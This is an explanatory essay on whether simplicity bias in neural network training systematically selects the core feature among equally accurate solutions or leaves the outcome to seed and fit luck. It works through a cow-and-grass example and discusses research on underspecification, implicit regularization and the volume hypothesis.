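# Whether simplicity bias makes gradient descent's choice among equally accurate solutions systematic rather than lucky

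## What would it mean for training to find the right solution by luck?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to learn simple functions, or to rely on simple features, when more complex ones fit the data equally well. It matters because many functions can usually fit the same examples and score equally well in testing, yet training returns only one. When that function turns out to be right, we can ask whether something led training to it or whether the people who trained the network got lucky.

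### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training a network to recognise cows starts with a training set, in this case photographs that each come with a correct answer, "cow" or "no cow", called the label. A feature is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. The raw input from a photograph is just pixels, so the network has to compute the features that interest people, such as a texture or an outline.

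Training usually starts from random weights. The network makes predictions for a batch of photographs, and a loss function turns those predictions into a single number, the loss, which measures how far they are from the labels. Gradient descent, in the description of Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, then adjusts the weights again and again to bring the loss down. Each step follows the rule

w ← w − η∇L(w)

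where w stands for all the weights together, L(w) is the loss, ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. So the procedure walks downhill from wherever it began. If several quite different settings of the weights bring the loss to zero, the loss does not rank them. The route downhill may still favour some over others, and a preference of that kind, which comes from the training procedure and not from any penalty written into the objective, goes by the name of implicit regularization.

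The random seed is the number that fixes the random parts of a run, usually the initial weights and the order of the examples, though practice varies. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls both in one set of image experiments and only the initial weights in the others. Either way, changing the seed reruns the same recipe on the same data with different random values.

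Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Developers measure it on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. In-distribution accuracy is the score on held-out data from the same pool as the training set. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the score on data drawn differently, such as photographs from another country or another kind of camera. A network can do very well on the first and badly on the second.

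### Cows and grass

Suppose that every training photograph of a cow has grass in the background, and that no photograph without a cow has any grass. Two rules fit this data. One outputs "cow" when the photograph contains a cow shape, the other when it contains grass. Both score 100% on the training set and on the held-out photographs, which come from the same pool and have the same pattern. The rules disagree only on photographs that have a cow without grass or grass without a cow. For a cow on a beach, for example, the shape rule outputs "cow" and the grass rule outputs "no cow".

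Cow shape is the core feature here because the target rule ties it to the label, so it stays predictive when circumstances change. Grass is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the accidental correlation is absent. Which feature is core depends on what the network is for. A surveyor who needs a pasture detector could use the same photographs with each "cow" label changed to "pasture", and then grass would be core and cow shape spurious. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) accept this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, writing that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that a network cannot infer it from the training data.

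The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). They gave a commercial image-tagging service a picture of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. This was an illustration using a handful of pictures. Their experiment used images from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on some camera sites had an error rate of 19% at those sites and 41% at new sites in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the rates to 8% and 20%, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double.

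Newer models have the same weakness. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that matched them less and less well. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best and worst matches, and the decline appeared in all 35 vision models tested. When six representative models saw only the scenery, with the object painted out, they still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. But the same models lost only about 12 to 16 points when they saw the object on a neutral background, so they rely mostly on the object, with some help from the setting. The toy example simplifies this into an all-or-nothing choice between shape and grass to keep the argument clear, but real networks combine features.

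Geirhos and colleagues built a nearly all-or-nothing case. They trained a small fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always sat in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location, and once the researchers broke the link between location and label, it did no better than guessing. They add that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. The two kinds of network differ in inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one function rather than another when both fit the training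 data.

### When the score cannot decide

The cow problem is an instance of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline (the whole procedure from data to finished model) underspecified when it can return many predictors with similar held-out performance. This matters when those predictors behave differently on other data. The shape rule and the grass rule both score 100% on the held-out data, so that score is no evidence for either over the other.

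This differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which a model scores better by using the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information missing from the image, so the best-scoring model had to use them. In the cow example, a model could use a perfect rule without losing accuracy, but training might or might not find that rule.

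*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) describes a closely related idea. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if competing models are almost equally accurate but give conflicting predictions. In a well-known dataset on whether defendants reoffend, the paper reports a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of the people.

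Their formal version counts conflicts on the training data. Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree on an example only if one of them is wrong about it, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Both cow rules have an error rate of zero on the training data, so they have no conflicts there. In general, the more accurate two rules are on a set of data, the less we can learn from that data about how they differ. The cow rules exhibit multiplicity only in the looser sense, which includes the beach.

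### The stopped clock

Philosophers have a precise notion of the luck at issue. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to be right. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the clock broke exactly twelve hours earlier, and the person comes to believe, correctly, that it is noon. She has good reason to believe it, and still she does not know it. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, uses the standard name for this, veritic luck: luck in a belief's being true, given how the person formed it. Luck in coming by the evidence is a different and harmless thing. A bank teller who glimpses a robber's face because his mask slips has been lucky, but she does know who robbed the bank. The condition meant to exclude veritic luck is safety, which requires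 that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Five minutes later the same clock would have produced a false belief, so the belief about noon was not safe. (Philosophers dispute how to spell out "easily" and "in the same way".)

The belief in question can be the developer's, so the network doesn't need to have beliefs. She trains a model, sees 100% accuracy on the held-out photographs and concludes that it recognises cows. Even if she is right, we can ask whether she could easily have been wrong.

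### Seed luck and fit luck

She could have been wrong if training with another seed had produced the grass rule. She would have followed the same procedure, seen the same 100% accuracy and drawn the same conclusion, which would have been false. Seed luck is success that depends on which random seed was drawn.

Now suppose instead that every seed returns the shape rule. She could train the model a thousand times and get a cow detector each time. But the surveyor who wants to detect pastures, working from the same photographs with the same code, would also get a cow detector each time. It would score perfectly on held-out photographs, then fail on pastures without cows. The procedure has a fixed bias that suits her task but not his. Fit luck is success that depends on such a bias happening to suit the task.

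The stopped clock is closer to this second case. Its reading never varies, so the luck lies entirely in whether someone looks when that reading is correct. Seed luck is more like a clock whose hands somebody spins before each glance. But the comparison does not show that fit luck is as damaging as the stopped clock's luck. That depends on whether the surveyor's task counts as something the developer could easily have faced, and the answer may differ between applications.

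Suppose the developer wants the model to identify cows by their shape, and let p be the share of seeds for which training produces the shape rule. There are three possible situations.

| Situation | p | Held-out accuracy | Result on photographs of cows on beaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection varies by seed | between 0 and 1 | 100% in every run | Some runs succeed, others fail |
| Selection is regular and lands on the core feature | 1 | 100% in every run | Every run succeeds |
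| Selection is regular and lands on the spurious feature | 0 | 100% in every run | Every run fails |

The held-out score is the same in every row, so a developer who looks only at that score can't tell the three cases apart, even by retraining with new seeds. Testing the retrained models on beaches as well would distinguish them. In practice, p can also be very close to 0 or 1, and a success that 99 in 100 seeds would repeat involves much less seed luck than one that only half of them would repeat.

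In real networks, the choice between equally accurate solutions sometimes varies between training runs and is sometimes consistent. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other requires the parentheses to nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. The researchers then tested them on strings that separate the rules, such as ")(", where the counts match but the parentheses don't nest. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed. The sixty one-layer networks trained with weight decay, a standard pressure towards small weights, all followed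 the counting rule. Whether those sixty succeeded depends on which rule someone wanted them to learn.

Uniform failure across runs can come from the training procedure's inductive bias as well as from the data. D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between runs as the mark of underspecification, and they associate uniform failure with data that reward the wrong feature. But if inductive bias led every seed to the grass rule, every run would fail on the beach in the same way, even though an equally accurate shape rule was available.

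Their remark that an underspecified pipeline returns an "arbitrarily chosen predictor" also depends on the pipeline being sensitive only to in-distribution performance. A pipeline biased towards simplicity would not meet that condition. Simplicity is commonly measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write a function down in a chosen code. Nearly any seed might then lead training to the simplest rule, by some such measure, that fits the data.

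People draw opposite conclusions from that possibility. Some argue that success isn't luck, because simplicity bias makes training systematically find simple rules, and the rules behind real tasks tend to be simple too. Others argue that success still depends on luck. The seed no longer matters, but the simplest feature has to happen to be the core one, and if it isn't, every run makes the same mistake.

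## Where does the preference for simple solutions come from?

Researchers have traced simplicity bias to several sources. Gradient descent may end at the fit with the smallest weights, or it may learn some parts of a problem before others. The bias may also exist before training starts, because a network with random weights is already likely to compute a simple function. These explanations are compatible, but "simple" means something different in each. They also have different implications for whether gradient descent is responsible for the choice between equally accurate solutions.

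### The smallest weights that fit

Suppose a model classifies photographs using two features, x₁ for cow shape and x₂ for grass, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. The label y is +1 for "cow" and −1 for "no cow". Every training photograph with a cow has the features (3, 1), and every one without a cow has (−3, −1), so x = y(3, 1). Either feature alone predicts the training labels perfectly.

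To fit the labels exactly, the weights must satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. That is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many settings work. The weights (1/3, 0) use only shape, and the weights (0, 1) use only grass. Even (−1, 4) works, though its negative first weight makes shape evidence against a cow.

Gradient descent now trains the model on squared loss, half the squared difference between output and label. For a single example the gradient is (w·x − y)x, where w·x is the output and y is the label. This is always a multiple of x, and every x in the training set is a multiple of (3, 1), so every step moves the weights along that direction. If they start at zero, they can only end at a multiple c(3, 1). Fitting the labels requires 9c + c = 1, so c = 0.1 and the trained weights are (0.3, 0.1). On a cow photograph the output is 1, of which shape contributes 0.9 and grass 0.1.

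These are also the smallest weights that fit, measured by the norm ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂²). Every other solution adds a nonzero multiple of (1, −3), which makes the vector longer because it is perpendicular to (3, 1). More generally, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent from the origin reaches the minimum-norm solution of any underdetermined least-squares problem, meaning one where the data don't determine all the weights. This is a simple example of implicit regularization, because the loss has no term that favors small weights.

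But "small" depends on the units. Suppose we multiply the grass measurement by 10, so that x = y(3, 10). The same argument gives the weights (3/109, 10/109), and grass now supplies 100/109 of the output, or about 92%, even though the photographs contain the same information as before. In this model, a feature's share of the output is its squared size divided by the sum of the squared sizes, so changing the scale alone can change which feature dominates.

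The difference appears when the features conflict. Suppose a photograph of a cow on a beach has the features (3, −1). The original model outputs 0.8, which means "cow". On the new scale, the photograph's features are (3, −10), and the retrained model outputs about −0.83, which means "no cow".

Networks usually start from random weights instead of zero, so the seed can affect which solution training reaches. Training corrects the part of the starting weights along (3, 1) but leaves the part along (1, −3) unchanged, because no example has a component in that direction. For example, at the original scale, weights that start at (−0.5, 1.5) output 0 on both training examples. Training adds (0.3, 0.1), so they end at (−0.2, 1.6). They fit the data perfectly, since 3(−0.2) + 1.6 = 1, but they output −2.2 on the beach photograph, so this model relies on grass.

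How often that happens depends on how large the starting weights are, so the same mechanism can leave a lot to the luck of the seed or almost nothing. If each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about a third of seeds produce a model that gets the beach photograph wrong. With a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly one seed in 80,000 does.

### When the weights never stop growing

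Classifiers usually train on a different loss, such as the logistic loss, which for a single training example is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). This loss approaches zero as the output moves further to the correct side, but never reaches it. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning some weights put every example on the correct side. Scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Training therefore has no smallest-norm solution to converge to, and the norm of the weights grows to infinity. The direction of the weight vector can still converge, and it alone determines how the model classifies an input.

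Soudry and colleagues proved that it settles on the maximum-margin direction. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, and the maximum-margin classifier is the one that makes this distance as large as possible. Their theorem gives the weights after t steps as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the smallest vector that satisfies y ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training example, and the remainder ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t. This holds for any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any small enough learning rate.

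The proof relies on the exponential shape of the loss, which late in training makes nearly all of the gradient come from the examples closest to the boundary. The weights therefore grow as a combination of those examples, the property that identifies the maximum-margin solution. This growth eventually becomes much larger than the starting weights.

In the two-feature model, the maximum-margin direction is again (3, 1), so shape still ends up with 90% of the output. However, the seed's influence now shrinks as training continues. If the weights start at (−0.5, 1.5) again, training can't remove that vector, but it adds a growing multiple of (3, 1) to it. Once the output on cow photographs passes 3.75, the model also gets the cow on the beach right. By then the loss is about 0.02, and training accuracy has been 100% since the first step.

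Gradient descent usually takes a very long time to approach the maximum-margin direction. For almost all datasets, the distance to that direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues use this difference to explain why training can keep improving a model long after the loss looks negligible. A developer who stops training at a negligible loss may therefore stop while the seed still affects how the model behaves on the beach.

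Known bounds limit how often large-margin classifiers make mistakes on new data from the same source. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses those bounds to explain why gradient descent can generalise (do well on new data) even when infinitely many directions fit the training set. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), deep linear networks, which stack layers with no nonlinearity between them, also have the same bias in the limit.

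For nonlinear networks, the outcome can be more lopsided than 90 to 10. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, started from a maximum-margin theorem for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. They considered data in which one feature separates the classes with a single threshold, while the others need a more complicated boundary. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network relies only on the single-threshold feature, however many others there are. Their theorem assumes that the features vary independently within each class, which real features such as shape and texture rarely do.

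### Strong patterns first

These theorems describe where training would end if it ran forever, but real training stops, so the order in which a network learns things also matters. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises an experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier could account for most of what a deep network had learned early in training. The network learned the more complex parts of the function later.

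Adding a layer to the cow model shows how learning one feature faster can lead the model to rely on it almost entirely. The model now computes u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, so each feature passes through two equal weights. The gradient for u₁ includes u₁ itself, so a small weight grows like savings under compound interest. With features (3, 1), the growth rate of u₁ is always three times that of u₂. If both start at 0.01 and training takes small steps, u₁ has grown about 58-fold by the time the model fits the labels, and u₂ only about fourfold. Shape then supplies 99.85% of the output, and u₂ stops growing because there is no error left to increase it.

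The data and the learning rule are the same as before, and the weights again start near zero. Only the way the weights enter the function has changed, and this moved the split from 90–10 to nearly 100–0. Units still matter, because if grass were on the larger scale, its weight would grow fastest and take almost the whole split.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) develops a general theory of this kind of staged learning. In a two-layer linear network with small random weights, each pattern that links inputs to outputs has a strength s, and the weights along that pattern initially grow like e^(st), where t is training time. Suppose the strongest pattern has strength s₁, the next has s₂, and the weights start at about size ε. When the weights along the strongest pattern reach a size of about 1, those along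 the next are still only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). If the second pattern is half as strong and ε is 0.0001, they are only about 0.01, and a smaller ε would make them smaller still.

The loss drops as the network learns the strongest pattern, then levels off. During this plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but some directions still lead downhill. The network's response to the next pattern grows slowly until it is large enough to make the loss drop again.

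A wide network can behave like a narrow one during this process. If two hidden units have identical weights, they get identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one effective unit. Zhang and colleagues show that the best solution available to a narrow network is also a point of zero gradient in every wider network of the same type. Training can move past a series of such points, gaining one or a few effective units at a time. In this theory, a simple solution is one that needs few effective units. These units are filters in a convolutional network and attention heads, which combine information from different positions, in a transformer. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, a simple function has few kinks.

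Networks don't always learn in stages for the same reason. In linear networks, the strengths of the patterns in the data determine the order in which they are learned. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, which include a simplified form of attention, larger units grow faster, so the units that happen to start largest learn first. The random seed therefore determines which unit learns first, though that needn't change the function the network finally computes.

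The theory's detailed analysis covers only two-layer networks trained with very small steps from small weights, and part of the argument is heuristic. With larger starting weights, the same architectures can learn smoothly instead of in stages. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a narrower result about the first stage. Along the fastest route away from zero weights, one direction in each of the deeper layers outweighs all the others, by an amount that grows with depth.

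### Simple functions are common among random networks

Simple functions might also win because a network has more ways to express them. Imagine filling in the weights at random, without any training, and recording which function the network computes. Let P(f) be the chance that the result is the function f. For some networks this chance obeys a bound of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

where K(f) is the complexity of f in bits, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling on P(f).

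The idea comes from algorithmic information theory. If somebody types random bits into a computer, a particular program of K bits turns up with probability 2^(−K), so outputs that have a short program appear far more often than outputs that need a long one. In a neural network, the random weights correspond to the random bits. The formula gives only an upper bound on how often a function appears, so complex functions must be rare, but some simple functions may be rare too.

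Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias explains what trained networks do. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), dropped the question mark. They worked with Boolean functions of seven inputs, which take seven bits and return one. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low when the string is full of repeated patterns. (Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly.)

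The researchers trained fully connected networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. Since each untested output could be 0 or 1, 2⁶⁴ functions (roughly 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random would, on average, get half of the test outputs right.

Trained networks might do better than chance because of some property other than simplicity. To test this, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions in networks whose units use tanh, an S-shaped function. In such networks, increasing the variance of the random initial weights weakens the bias. The team compared standard deviations of 1 and 8, training networks from 1,000 random initialisations until they fit all 64 examples.

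When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer test errors than the weakly biased ones. This advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. No-free-lunch theorems guarantee that the advantage disappears on average over all possible targets. The function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while the weakly biased networks typically learned a more complex one.

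Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased networks, with random weights, produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. Most of the functions these networks produced were still complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If P(f), the probability that random weights produce a function f, falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to give any level of complexity. If P(f) falls slightly more slowly, like 2^(−0.9K), then adding 100 bits of complexity makes the functions at that level, taken together, about 1,000 times as likely.

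Even the strongly biased networks found many different functions from different initialisations, so the bias makes some functions more likely but doesn't determine which one a network finds. For a rough estimate in the cow problem, suppose that only the shape rule and the grass rule fit the data, that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), and that training returns each rule in proportion to its P(f). If the shape rule is one bit shorter, two thirds of seeds return it. If it is ten bits shorter, 99.9% do. The influence of the seed would therefore depend on how much the two rules differ in complexity.

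One weakness of the experiment is that changing the variance of the starting weights changes both P(f) and where gradient descent begins. A calculation in the same work provides better evidence. The researchers combined the bias of untrained networks with a measure of how closely functions of each complexity can match the target, to predict how often training would return functions of each complexity. The prediction captured the main trends for both kinds of network. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also got worse as the variance rose, although the researchers could not carry out the full calculation for them.

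### Does the bias belong to gradient descent or to the architecture?

If training returned functions in proportion to P(f), gradient descent would do little more than find a fit, and the bias would come from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights. In 2021, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, with what random sampling of weights would give. They reported that the two roughly agreed across many datasets and architectures. Joar Skalse, a co-author of that study, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the map from weights to functions mainly determines the bias, and that changing the optimizer usually matters much less than changing the architecture.

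The two-feature model shows why it is hard to tell from the final weights whether the preference for simple solutions comes from gradient descent or from the random draw of initial weights. If we draw both weights from a normal distribution and keep only the draws that satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ = 1, the remaining weights have exactly the same distribution as those gradient descent reaches on squared loss when it starts from random draws from that normal distribution.

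With logistic loss, gradient descent and random sampling give different results. Among random weights that classify both training examples correctly, about 80% also recognise the cow on the beach, so random weights already favour shape in this case. Gradient descent strengthens that preference. From every starting point, it reaches weights that recognise the cow if it runs for long enough.

Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison on real networks, using a method they called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network happens to fit the training data. When tested, these networks did about as well as networks trained by SGD. The team's volume hypothesis is that solutions that generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that don't, so almost any method of fitting the training data will find one that generalises well.

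Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that its result depended on the earlier team's choice to start SGD from unusually large weights. Large weights produce extreme outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the labels are right, and training more or less stops. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy from large weights and 96.3% from a standard starting scale, while randomly sampled networks averaged 82.8%.

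That is strong evidence that gradient descent contributes. In the ReLU networks Peleg and Hein used, rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change how the network classifies anything, so the sampled networks did equally well at every scale. P(f), the odds of drawing each classifier, stayed the same while SGD gained about 13 points, so it can't explain the gain. They also started SGD from sampled networks that already fit the data perfectly, and it improved nearly all of them.

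They also found that the architecture matters. Making networks wider helped SGD but barely helped random sampling, so they attribute that benefit to SGD. Making networks deeper tended to hurt both, which they attribute to the architecture. These results all come from two-class problems with at most 32 training examples, because random sampling would take too many tries to fit more, and a classifier that guesses by coin flip would already fit 32 labels only about once in four billion tries.

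Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct a hidden matrix from partial measurements. They proved that Guess and Check gets worse as width grows, until it does no better than ignoring the training data, but improves as depth grows, until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw, so the effect of depth seems to depend on the problem.

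In the latest reply, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data matters. They noticed that the experiments against the hypothesis used very few examples, while a study by Yang and colleagues that mostly supported it used many. To test training sets of intermediate size, they used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, using a method from statistical physics. This gives the typical test accuracy of a random perfect fit without having to find one by guessing. The table shows their results for the basic model on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Gradient descent here used the whole training set at every step.

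| Dataset | Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture takes over as data accumulate.

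The gap in percentage points did shrink in most of their comparisons, but gradient descent's relative advantage grew on MNIST. The typical random fit there made about 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and about 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. Pakman and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with two-valued weights are very different from ordinary ones.

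A more basic difficulty is that most of these experiments compare test accuracy, which would be the same for the shape rule and the grass rule. If random sampling returned the shape rule half the time and gradient descent returned it every time, their test accuracies would be identical.

Any bias in the random starting weights must also persist through training to affect the final solution. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network with plain SGD at a low learning rate and varied only the scale of the starting weights. Training accuracy stayed above 99.5%, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for much longer barely changed the spread, but the spread disappeared with a well-tuned standard recipe that included weight decay. Similarly, in the two-feature model,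 plain gradient descent never changes the leftover part of the starting weights, while weight decay shrinks it a little at every step.

If the volume hypothesis fully explained the bias, it would be misleading to call the choice gradient descent's. Almost any procedure that fits the data would return the same kinds of function, and the real choice would be that of the architecture and the distribution of starting weights. If the bias came entirely from the optimizer, the choice would literally be gradient descent's, and a different optimizer could produce a different rule. Soudry and colleagues stress that their maximum-margin result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam, a popular alternative, changes the bias.

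The evidence suggests that the preference has more than one source. Peleg and Hein's result is hard to explain without a contribution from SGD, and Mingard and colleagues, who emphasise the architecture, accept that SGD can add useful biases of its own. But the solutions that gradient descent favours can change with the network, as the extra layer in the cow model shows. "Gradient descent's choice" is accurate only as shorthand for the effect of the whole training setup, including the architecture, the starting weights and the scale of the inputs.

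### More than one kind of simplicity

These mechanisms don't necessarily favour the same functions. Multiplying the recorded values for grass by ten reverses which feature dominates the minimum-norm solution, but it hardly changes the number of bits needed to write down "output cow if there is grass". The size of the margin also depends on how the features are scaled. Counting effective units gives another ranking, which depends on what a unit in the given architecture can compute.

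Parity shows more sharply that a rule with a short description can be very hard for gradient descent to find. A k-parity rule is true when an odd number of k chosen bits are 1. It takes only a few words to state, so it has a short description in most codes. But *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which standard networks with n input bits needed on the order of n^(O(k)) training steps, a power of n that rises with k. The same paper mentions networks with specially designed activation functions that are biased towards complex functions, so even the direction of the bias varies between networks.

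The claim that "training picks the simplest rule that fits" is therefore incomplete. It can be tested only if someone chooses a measure of simplicity before looking at what the network learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) does this, using description length to predict which features a network will use.

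## Can one predict which feature a network will rely on?

Before Marty and colleagues did so, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) chose a measure of simplicity and then checked whether networks followed it, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built artificial datasets in which several features predict the label, and ranked those features by complexity before training any networks.

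### One simple feature against many complex ones

One measure of a feature's complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. Suppose the feature is a single number, with one class below zero and the other above it. One cut separates the classes, and the feature is linear. In a 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate along the number line in five bands, so a classifier needs four cuts. A 7-slab feature needs six.

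Shah and colleagues randomised features to find out which ones a trained network uses. They replaced a feature's value in each test example with its value from another example, chosen regardless of label, and left everything else unchanged. In the cow problem, this would mean swapping the photographs' backgrounds at random. Accuracy would drop to 50% if the network relied only on grass and would stay the same if it ignored grass. They also compared the network's raw outputs before and after, because its confidence can fall without any of its answers changing.

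In their standard setup, each example had one linear feature and 49 more complex "5-slab" features, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly. The networks relied on the linear feature alone. Randomising it reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising all 49 others left even their raw outputs essentially unchanged. The result was the same for a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on data with one linear feature and 249 complex ones.

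Without the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features weren't too hard to learn. The ranking also held among nonlinear features. Given one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, networks used only the 5-slab one.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer whose inputs are a linear feature, a 3-slab feature and noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the linear feature exceed those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly like the square root of the number of inputs. A classifier that used both features would keep the examples further from its boundary, so the network ends up with a smaller margin than it could have had. This is consistent with the maximum-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues, which covers linear classifiers, because those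 can't use slabs.

In the image version of the experiment, each example in one class joins a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and each example in the other joins a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digits, and randomising the photographs made no difference. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

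The digit experiment is weaker evidence for a predictive measure than the slab experiments, because nobody counted the linear pieces in each feature's decision boundary. Shah and colleagues treated the digits as the simple feature by analogy, which is reasonable but relies on intuition about pictures. The digits were also slightly more accurate in practice, so the experiment did not quite test a choice between equally accurate features.

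The networks may still have encoded information about the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the same task and finds that networks do respond to the photograph when one keeps only their top-ranked components. A network can apparently represent a feature without that feature affecting its final answer.

### When the simple feature is less accurate

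Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature less predictive. In 10% of examples, its value fell in a narrow band around zero that gave no information about the label, so the best rule based on it could be right only 95% of the time. The other 49 features, all 7-slabs, still predicted every label. The networks used the linear feature anyway and scored about 95% on new examples. One unlucky choice of settings doesn't explain this result, because for each network size the researchers tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and reported the one that did best on validation data.

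So the bias can reduce accuracy even on data from the same source as the training set. But networks don't always rely on the simple feature alone. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, made the photograph determine the label and paired each digit with two kinds of photograph. A 1, for example, always came with a car or a cat, so the digit narrowed down the label but didn't determine it.

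Du then tested the network on images that broke the pairing. The network classified 99.73% of the images with a 1 as either a car or a cat, and within that group it labelled 99% of the dogs as cats. It had learned to use the digit to narrow the options to two and the photograph to choose between them. The network still used the digit, the simple feature, even though the photograph alone would have been enough. It learned the complex feature as well because the digit alone didn't determine the class.

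### Choosing the shortest description

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues quantifies how much the simple feature must leave unexplained before a network switches to a more complex one.

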